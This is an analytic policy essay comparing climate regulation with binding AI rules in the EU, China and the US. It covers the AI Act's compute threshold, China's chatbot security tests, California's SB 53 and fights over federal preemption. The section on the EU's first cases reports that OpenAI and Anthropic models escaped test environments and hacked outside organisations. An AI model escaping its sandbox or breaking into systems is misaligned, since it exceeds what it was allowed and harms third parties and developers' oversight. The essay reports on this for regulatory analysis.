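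The system did not cause all of this fall, since renewable energy became cheaper and Europe had a severe recession in the same period. Antoine Dechezleprêtre, Daniel Nachtigall and Frank Venmans tried to isolate its effect by comparing regulated plants with similar plants that were too small for the rules to cover. They found that the system reduced emissions by around 10 percent between 2005 and 2012, with no significant effect on profits or jobs. This is better evidence than the total fall, because the unregulated plants faced the same recession. Permits were cheap for much of that period.

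The EU has also attempted the border charge that Barrett thought impractical. Since January 2026, importers of steel, cement and several other goods have been liable for the emissions from producing those goods. If a manufacturer supplies no reliable emissions figures, officials use default values.

Most of the world's emissions have no carbon price. The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) counts 87 carbon taxes and trading systems, which cover just over 29 percent of global emissions at an average price of nearly $21 a tonne. If that average applies only to covered emissions, the average across all emissions is about $6 a tonne. A commission led by the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Nicholas Stern estimated in 2017 that meeting the Paris goals would require a price of $50 to $100 a tonne by 2030, along with other policies.

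### The Clean Air Act and the endangerment finding

The United States has no national carbon price. Its federal climate rules came from the Clean Air Act, a 1970 law that Congress wrote mainly to address smog and soot. The Act requires the EPA to set standards for new vehicles if their emissions contribute to air pollution that may endanger public health or welfare. In 2003 the agency decided that it had no power to regulate greenhouse gases this way and would not do so even if it could.

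Massachusetts and other plaintiffs challenged that decision. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act. The court did not order the agency to regulate them, but ruled that the agency could refuse only for reasons based on the science or the statute. It also let Massachusetts sue over the gradual loss of its coastline, although American cars caused only a small part of the warming. The Supreme Court took a more generous view of remote harm than the court in the collider case did.

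In December 2009 the EPA issued its "endangerment finding", which concluded that six greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. The finding required the agency to write standards for vehicles, though it set no limits itself, and similar findings supported rules for power plants and oil wells. The EPA could therefore regulate greenhouse gases under an old statute, without any vote in Congress.

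The power-plant rules changed with each president. The Obama administration's Clean Power Plan of 2015 aimed to cut the sector's carbon dioxide emissions by 32 percent from 2005 levels by 2030. The Supreme Court suspended the plan before it took effect and ruled in 2022 that Congress had not authorised its approach of shifting generation from coal to cleaner sources. Michigan Public's *Trump's EPA repeals pollution limits on fossil fuel power plants* (2026) reports that the country nevertheless met the target well before 2030, because gas and renewable energy replaced coal. In 2024 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required some plants to capture 90 percent of their carbon dioxide.

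On 12 February 2026 the EPA withdrew the endangerment finding and repealed all its greenhouse-gas standards for road vehicles. According to *Final Rule* (2026), its summary of the legal grounds, the agency now believes that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to set vehicle standards to address global climate change. It also argues that such standards are futile because they cannot materially affect the climate.

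The futility argument resembles Sunstein's account of why countries refuse climate treaties, and it would excuse nearly every emitter if all used it. The argument from the Act's text is more serious, because the Supreme Court has become less willing to let agencies infer major powers from old statutes. But the agency has to reconcile its reading with the 2007 decision, which rejected a similar claim about its authority.

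The repeal took effect in April. Twenty-four states have challenged it, along with cities, environmental groups and others. Harvard's environmental and energy law programme warns that if the courts accept the agency's main argument, future administrations could not use the Act to regulate greenhouse gases either. *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding* (Lotshaw, 2026) reports that in early October a federal appeals court refused to suspend the repeal during a lawsuit by a group of young people. The courts had not decided the main challenge by then.

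A few limits on power plant emissions remain. In September the EPA repealed most of the 2024 rule, effective 16 November. National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026) explains that efficiency and fuel standards for new gas turbines are still in place, as are older standards for new coal plants. The agency has proposed to repeal these too, and AP's *EPA eliminates rule that limits planet-warming greenhouse gas emissions from power plants* says a final decision is expected in 2027.

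| Question | Paris Agreement | EU Emissions Trading System | US Clean Air Act, vehicles and power plants, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the rule cover? | The emissions in each country's plan | Power stations, heavy industry, some flights and ships | Some new power plants; no road vehicles |
| At what stage? | Before and during each period of the plan | Each year, after the company has emitted the gas | When a company builds and runs a new plant |
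| What must the party do? | Submit and renew a plan, take measures, report | Hand over one permit per tonne | Meet standards for efficiency, fuel or partial carbon capture |
| Who checks? | Expert reviewers and a committee | Independent verifiers and national authorities | The EPA and state agencies |
| What follows a breach? | Questions and advice | At least €100 per tonne, and the missing permits | Fines and court orders |

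### Leaving the treaties

The United States can leave the treaties more easily than it can settle what its own statute means. It joined Paris in 2016, left in 2020 and rejoined in 2021 with a pledge to halve its emissions from 2005 levels by 2030. President Trump then withdrew the country again, effective 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations' formal notice to the other parties, *United States of America* (2025). Iran, Libya and Yemen are the only other countries outside the agreement.

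In January 2026 Trump also ordered withdrawal from the framework convention. No other country has announced that it will leave. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) records that the government gave notice on 27 February 2026 and that its membership ends a year later. In late 2026 the United States therefore remains a party to the convention but not to the Paris Agreement. Once it has left the convention, a future president will have to rejoin it before rejoining the Paris Agreement, and American lawyers disagree about whether rejoining the convention needs a new Senate vote.

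Withdrawing from the Paris Agreement may not end all of a state's legal duties on climate. In July 2025, the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on climate change at the request of the UN General Assembly. The judges held unanimously that governments have limited discretion over their Paris plans. Each plan must reflect the country's highest possible ambition, and together the plans must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The court also found that customary international law, which applies whether or not a state has joined a treaty, requires states to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating private companies. A state that fails to do so may owe compensation if the claimant can prove a sufficiently direct link to the damage.

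The advisory opinion is not binding, although national courts may follow its reasoning. It gives some support to the argument by Druzin and colleagues that states already have a duty to act against catastrophic risks from AI, since the duty to prevent harm across borders also applies beyond the climate. On climate, however, the judges could rely on assessments by the UN's climate science panel, which governments had accepted. Experts still disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction, so a court would find it much harder to decide what due diligence requires.

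### The Antalya conference

The parties to the climate treaties met in Antalya, Türkiye, in November 2026 for COP31 but failed to adopt the proposed Antalya Pact, which was meant to give the conference's overall political message. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that the parties disagreed mainly over whether to repeat a 2023 commitment to move away from fossil fuels. The European Union, Panama and the Marshall Islands were among those who objected to the last draft, which did not mention fossil fuels.

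Accounts differ on who was responsible for the collapse of the "Antalya pact" at COP 31. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for threatening to walk out and say many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weak provisions on finance. In Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, sources in the Turkish presidency say that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels, but that the EU then objected to provisions on trade.

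The conference did settle 36 agenda items, including rules for carbon markets and the management of a fund for adaptation. The pact would have imposed few, if any, new binding duties, so the headlines about a collapse somewhat exaggerate the loss. The parties also failed to agree on guidance about what national plans should contain, the part of the Paris Agreement that gives governments the most freedom. This failure was less prominent but may matter more. The parties have never adopted a rule for deciding such matters by vote, so a few determined governments can block a decision. By contrast, the Montreal Protocol allows its parties to tighten existing limits by a two-thirds majority if they cannot reach consensus.

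### How much of the risk the rules cover

Each year, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares countries' plans with the cuts needed to meet the Paris goals. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), the world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2025, about as much as in 2024. UNEP has concluded that warming will now exceed 1.5°C. In the most ambitious scenario it still considers possible, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100.

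| Change in global emissions from 2025 | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for the most ambitious scenario | −18% | −45% |
| Latest national plans, if countries carry them out in full | −5 to −8% | −11 to −15% |

Countries' climate plans would deliver at most a third of the emissions cuts needed by 2035. UNEP's summary, which appears in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), puts the remaining gap at 16 billion tonnes a year, or 6 billion for the looser goal of keeping warming below 2°C. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) gives the projected warming by 2100 as 2.8°C under current policies and 2.6°C if countries carry out their plans. It would be 2.1°C if they also met their long-term net zero promises.

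This record can be read as evidence that states can regulate a global risk. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, projections of warming this century were 3 to 3.5°C, according to Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. Annual growth in emissions has slowed from an average of 1.7 percent between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 percent since 2016. UNEP also reports evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, and the European plants are a good example.

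Cheaper technology explains part of this improvement. Someone who looked only at the Clean Power Plan's target and later emissions would credit a rule that never took effect. But governments helped make solar power cheap. German subsidies created much of the early demand for panels, and Chinese industrial policy helped expand their production. As with the substitutes for CFCs, earlier policy made later restrictions less expensive.

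The other reading is that a field can have two nearly universal treaties, dozens of carbon prices and a world court opinion, and still be far from controlling the risk. The figures support this reading of the present, and in some respects the position is getting worse. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) projected 2.3 to 2.5°C of warming if countries fully implemented their national plans. A year later, the projection was 2.6°C. Anne Olhoff, a co-author of the 2026 report, attributes the change to the American withdrawal and to upward revisions of past emissions, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*.

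Climate policy therefore exists but leaves a large regulatory gap. AI probably has fewer rules than climate change, but copying climate policy would not necessarily make AI safe. The climate rules with the best evidence behind them charge particular companies for each tonne they emit, while much of the rest of climate policy consists of stating intentions and tracking how far results fall short of them.

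Incomplete rules also help more against climate change than they might against some dangers from AI. Five more years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current rate would raise peak warming by about 0.1°C, so a policy that prevents half of those emissions avoids roughly half of that increase. If the danger is that one developer loses control of one system, a law covering half of developers might make a disaster less likely, but it would do little to limit the damage if an uncovered developer caused one.

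## Binding AI rules in the European Union and China

China and the European Union were the first to impose binding rules on the developers of advanced AI. Chinese officials have vetted public generative AI services since August 2023, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Both wrote their rules around products offered to the public, so how the rules apply is least certain before release. In 2026, unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into other organisations' computers.

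### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 to regulate AI according to its use. The Act would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and regulate "high-risk" ones, such as software that sorts job applications. It was unclear how the Act would treat a model that could do hundreds of tasks but that nobody had yet sold for any of them.

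The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The position mentioned general-purpose AI but left most of the duties for the Commission to work out later. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for developers of general-purpose models. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct without penalties, partly to protect European start-ups such as Mistral AI. In December the negotiators compromised on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most powerful. Parliament endorsed the text in March 2024 and the Council in May, according to European Sources Online.

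The 2021 draft would have largely missed the technology that mattered most two years later, which supports the critics of early regulation. But it gave legislators a bill to amend when ChatGPT appeared, and they would probably have taken much longer without one.

### The compute threshold

Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Heavier duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", whose advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm in the EU. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP).

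Engineers usually estimate training compute with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

*N* is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Calculating how to adjust each parameter takes about 4 more.

The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. The estimated training compute of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is about 3 percent of the threshold.

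DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, shows the weakness of this measure. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, its estimated training compute is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold, although its developer reported results close to those of the leading models at the time. The formula also leaves out later training and the computation used to produce artificial training data, both of which the Commission's guidelines count.

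The law allows for the threshold being too high or too low. The Commission can designate a model below it as presenting a systemic risk if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it, and it has to update the threshold as technology changes. A company whose model is above the threshold can try to show that the model does not present a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The company has to supply the evidence, which is a mild form of the precautionary principle.

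A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so the Commission may hear about a model before training begins. The developer doesn't have to wait for a reply.

### Duties and the Code of Practice

The main duties of a provider of a model with systemic risk are to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack or theft. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers that concern the Commission, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss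 of control. A Californian developer in 2022 had no specific duties concerning these catastrophic harms.

The Act doesn't say how much testing is enough. In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, to fill in the detail. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter agrees to write a safety framework, decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, and send a report on each new model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The company also accepts deadlines for incident reports, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

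Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has the same legal duties. A company that does not follow the Code must show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way.

The Code gives developers considerable discretion. An AI developer proposes its own limits and the AI Office judges whether they are adequate, whereas in 1976 NIH decided which containment a biologist needed for each experiment. The Code's approach is understandable because the companies know the most about their models, but it also lets a company under commercial pressure write the first draft of its own safety standard.

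### Powers and fines

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could pay up to €15 million, or 15 percent of its turnover. Russell's proposed penalty of a tenth of revenue would cost the larger company €2 billion.

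A company that fails to hand over enough carbon permits owes a fixed sum for each tonne of emissions its permits don't cover. An AI developer can dispute whether it was negligent and whether its tests were adequate, first before the Commission and then before the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission also has to find out what happened inside the company before it can set a fine, and it has no equivalent of an emissions meter for judging a risk assessment.

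### The first cases

The EU's AI rules faced their first test before the European Commission's powers to enforce them took effect. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

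The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one group of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In the other group, the Office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release.

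OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the hacks, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for more information, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *AI must remain under human direction*. The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined any model provider by then.

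An earlier incident gives clearer evidence of a missed reporting duty. In May 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed the report the Act required. The reporting duty already applied in May, but the Commission could not impose fines until three months later.

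### Models in testing

It is still unclear whether the Act covers a model that its developer is only testing. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points to two clauses that exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Four members of the European Parliament argue that the current rules leave Europeans unprotected during this phase. They include Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act.

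The Commission disagrees, but its officials have given different accounts of when the duties begin. The Commission told Soares that they apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes an official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

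On the first reading, a developer that trains a powerful model without assessing its risks breaks the law even if nothing goes wrong, while on the second, the law applies only after the model has escaped, which is too late to prevent the escape. The text gives the first reading some support because it requires providers to deal with risks that stem from a model's "development". But this duty binds only providers of models that the Act covers, so it doesn't establish whether the Act covers an unreleased model.

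The Commission's case is strongest for a model that the developer later sells in Europe, since the company then has to account for how it assessed the risks. The case is weaker for a model used only inside the company. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a provider that builds a model into its own system and puts that system into service has generally placed the model on the market. Purely internal uses are excepted, unless the model has systemic risk. Even so, a company that used such a model only in its Californian offices could argue that it had never placed the model on the European market.

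Bloomberg's sources suggest getting around the problem by treating the hacks as failures of risk assessment during internal research. No court has ruled on this argument.

### What the Omnibus postponed and the Act omits

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, will now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028, 12 months later than planned. The Omnibus also bans, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

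Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the delay does not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. This oddly reverses the 2021 plan. In December 2026, the developer of a frontier model can face a fine, while a bank that uses AI to refuse loans does not yet have to meet the Act's high-risk duties. Narayanan and Kapoor would consider these postponed duties more important, because they apply where people use the technology.

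The Act's largest omission is pre-market approval. Pioneer could not sell maize 1507 to European farmers without authorisation, but a developer can train and release a frontier model without permission. The Act also does not limit how capable a model may be, and it exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes. A separate proposal would have made it easier for victims to sue AI providers, but the EU shelved it.

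Regulators can test a model only if they have access to it. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after American export control orders, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, and an official conceded that this could happen again. The Commission can threaten to exclude a company from the European market, but that is much less useful if the company's own government is blocking access.

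### China's filing and security assessment

China's rules grew out of its control of online content. In 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, required companies to file details of recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, require a similar filing and a security assessment for services offered to the public that could have the same effects.

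This is formally a filing, but in practice it works much like pre-market approval. The company assesses its own service and applies to the provincial internet regulator. Officials test the service, the national regulator reviews the application, and the company normally waits for registration before opening the service to the public. The national regulator had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024.

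A technical standard, first published in 2024, sets out the tests. A company preparing a chatbot has to do roughly the following:

1. Sample at least 4,000 items of its training data by hand and find at least 98 percent acceptable.
2. Write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, put at least 1,000 of them to the chatbot, and find at least 90 percent of the answers acceptable.
3. Show that the chatbot refuses at least 95 percent of a sample of questions that it should not answer.
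4. Show that it refuses no more than 5 percent of a sample of questions that it should answer, including some on Chinese politics and history.

Because of the last test, a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse every sensitive question. The standard is much more specific than anything in the AI Act, but its numbers mostly measure whether the chatbot produces forbidden content. The first group of risks covers violations of "core socialist values", such as incitement to subvert the state. The other groups include discrimination, breaches of privacy and copyright, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

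The 31 risks do not include a model escaping its developer's control. The 2024 standard mentions systems that could deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for them. A government-backed safety framework discussed loss of control and catastrophic misuse at greater length in 2025, but it is not legally binding. China therefore has a binding approval system for public AI services but almost no binding tests for the dangers that most worry critics of frontier AI.

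The Interim Measures exempt companies and research institutes that do not offer a service to the public in mainland China. Some research still needs an ethics review, including work on algorithms that can mobilise the public and on highly autonomous systems that could endanger health or safety. The review could catch a dangerous project before release, but only if the reviewers know what the researchers are really doing. Researchers can evade review, as He Jiankui did with a forged ethics approval.

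### Labels and human-like services

Since September 2025, Chinese providers have had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video. One label must be visible or audible to users, and another must be in the file's metadata. Online platforms have to check for the metadata label and warn users about material that appears to be AI-generated. The EU introduced similar duties in August 2026.

China's rules on human-like AI services followed in July 2026. They cover chatbots that imitate a personality and form an emotional relationship with the user. The regulator's December 2025 draft would require providers to remind users that they are talking to a machine, prompt them to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over if a user threatens suicide. Providers would also need a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a child.

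These harms are serious, and general consumer law often handles them badly. But the rules address a system's effect on the person talking to it, so they would do little about an agent that breaks into another company's network.

| Question | European Union, December 2026 | China, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What does the rule cover? | General-purpose models, with extra duties for those with systemic risk | Generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China |
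| At what stage? | From notification through release and use; coverage of internal testing is disputed | Mainly before public launch and during use |
| What must the company do? | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report incidents, secure the model | File its algorithm, pass a security assessment, control and label content |
| Who checks? | The AI Office and experts it appoints | Provincial and national internet regulators |
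| What follows a breach? | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction or recall | Warnings, correction orders, suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |

### Whether the rules drive developers away

Many European companies argue that the AI Act will leave Europe dependent on foreign technology. In July 2025 more than 40 of them, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked the Commission to suspend major parts of the Act for two years. Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice that month, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

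The EU's AI Act applies to any company that sells a model in the EU, so a developer can't escape it by moving its laboratory to California. Most frontier developers were also in the United States long before the Act, close to their investors and computing power. For both reasons, the simple argument that the Act drives AI development out of Europe is weak.

A company could instead keep its models out of Europe. Meta did this in 2024 with versions of Llama that could interpret images, although its complaint was mainly about data protection. If many developers followed, Europeans would lose useful products, and the Commission most of its leverage. Europeans would still be exposed to a model that attacked their computers from abroad.

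China offers some evidence that checks before release need not stop development. DeepSeek, Alibaba and others built highly capable models while the security assessment was in force. However, the regulator had softened its first draft of the rules in 2023, partly by exempting research that did not reach the public. China's experience provides little evidence about what would happen if a government required permission before training.

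### Whether they are too weak

The opposite criticism is that the Commission has strong legal powers but too few people to use them, and may be reluctant to confront American companies. Its AI Office employed around 125 people in late 2026, according to The New Indian Express. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, had earlier put the number working on safety at 40. Benifei thinks this is nowhere near enough. President Trump has also threatened the EU over its penalties on American technology companies, so a large fine could be politically damaging.

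The Commission replies that the Act is "fully fit for purpose" and has already forced providers to give it information. Four months is too short to judge enforcement, and the early briefings from OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that companies take the AI Office seriously. But Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could respond to an order by saying it had fixed the problem or replaced the model. He thinks regulators should clarify what they can demand to prevent the next incident, such as limits on a model's internet access.

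Critics object that the Chinese rules protect the state from unwelcome speech more than they protect the public from dangerous AI, and the content standard largely supports this objection. The best reply is that Chinese officials already examine AI services offered to the public before launch, so they could add a test for dangerous capabilities by changing a technical standard. The European Commission would need new legislation to require its permission before release.

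Even with a better test, the Chinese assessment would cover only services offered in mainland China. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies publish their models' parameters for anyone to download, so a user abroad can run and modify these models without any Chinese official checking the result.

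## AI rules in the United States

Most frontier developers are American companies, so American law can regulate their work more extensively than European or Chinese law can. In 2022, the United States had no rules written specifically for the catastrophic risks of their models. By December 2026, California could fine a large developer for failing to publish a safety plan or for violating its published plan. The federal government had no equivalent law and relied on voluntary reviews and a one-page accord, although it had also used export controls to restrict one company's model.

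### The reporting duty of 2023

President Biden's administration obtained voluntary safety pledges from AI companies in July 2023. That October, Executive Order 14110 added a binding reporting requirement under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. Companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP had to tell the Commerce Department about the training run, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of their safety tests. The EU later set its own threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

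President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to tell the government if they were building the largest models and to report their test results. Companies did not need permission, and their models did not have to meet any standard. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, while the Commerce Department's detailed reporting rule was still a draft.

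Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledges, told Sanger that the Biden administration issued the order because it knew pledges would not be enough (Sanger, 2026, *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*). The order lasted less than 15 months.

### California's two bills

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

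Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, a year later, and it took effect in January 2026. It has the same compute threshold but no compulsory audit, shutdown requirement or ban on unsafe releases. Most of its requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a report on each new model and a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The state can fine them for not following the framework.

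The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a model that evades its developer's control.

California's SB 53 is clearer than the EU's AI Act about models that a company hasn't released. A large developer must send the state's emergency office a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. The law also applies to a company that has only begun to train a frontier model. However, the company writes its own framework, and California has no equivalent of the EU's AI Office to judge whether the framework is good enough.

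### New York, Illinois and the auditors

New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill that would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 FLOP; the main duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in annual revenue |
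| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models; protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a safety framework; file details with a new state office |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
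| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028, a part of SB 1047 that California had given up. Audits are of little use if anyone can call themselves an auditor, and California has started to address this. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Newsom signed two laws that month, SB 813 on certifying independent AI evaluators and AB 1405 on registering AI auditors.

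The state fines are tiny relative to the companies' revenue. In August 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn (2026) cites in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* At that rate, California's maximum fine for one violation would equal about eight minutes of revenue, and New York's higher fine would equal about 24 minutes. Over a full year at the same rate, the EU's maximum of 3 percent would come to $1.95 billion.

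If obeying the law meant delaying a major model by a week, the fine alone would give a developer almost no reason to obey. However, a developer could face fines for several violations, and a public case would embarrass a company that markets itself as careful.

### Attempts to displace state law

Many technology companies would rather follow one federal law than fifty state ones. They want federal law to preempt, or override, state law, which normally requires an act of Congress or a regulation based on one. In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into a tax and spending bill. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. Supporters then tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill and failed again.

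On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened states that had "onerous" ones with the loss of some federal broadband money. The order could not itself void a state law. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress replace state rules with a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote in *The empty national AI policy framework* that "power does not regulate itself" and objected that the recommendations ignored who controls the technology.

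The administration also pressured individual state legislatures. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House, that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, much as California does. A House committee approved it without dissent. The White House then told Utah's Senate majority leader in a letter that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate. Fiefia has since won a state Senate seat from a sitting Republican and intends to reintroduce the bill.

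The best argument for federal preemption is that state laws can conflict. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, said at a debate in December that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). His association estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, but this figure rests on the group's own assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

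The argument is weaker for frontier safety than for online services. California and New York have almost the same thresholds, and a company that reports every serious incident within 72 hours will usually satisfy both. Banning new state laws would also be risky if Congress then failed to update federal law. In June 2026, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed preempting state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Fiefia responded that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

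Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would require developers using more than 10^26 FLOP to assess risks, report incidents and undergo independent audits, but would stop states from adding duties on these subjects. In November Trahan proposed replacing that restriction with a "floor", which would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one. Illinois could then still require annual audits if the federal law required less. This would protect the public better, but it would not give Schruers the single set of rules he wants.

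### Voluntary reviews and the Fable 5 restriction

In the spring of 2026 the administration became more worried about what frontier models could do to computer security. The Week's *AI* describes the change as a "policy pivot" by a White House that had repealed Biden's safety orders and threatened to sue states. A leaked draft of a new executive order was more modest and, according to Lawfare, mostly directed the government to strengthen its own defences against AI-assisted attacks.

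Trump signed the order in June. It invites developers to submit new models to the government, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model's abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The tests are classified. A participating company can give the government exclusive access for up to 30 days before a wider release. As with pre-market approval, the review comes before release, but companies can decline to take part. By June, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had also agreed to let a Commerce Department centre review their models.

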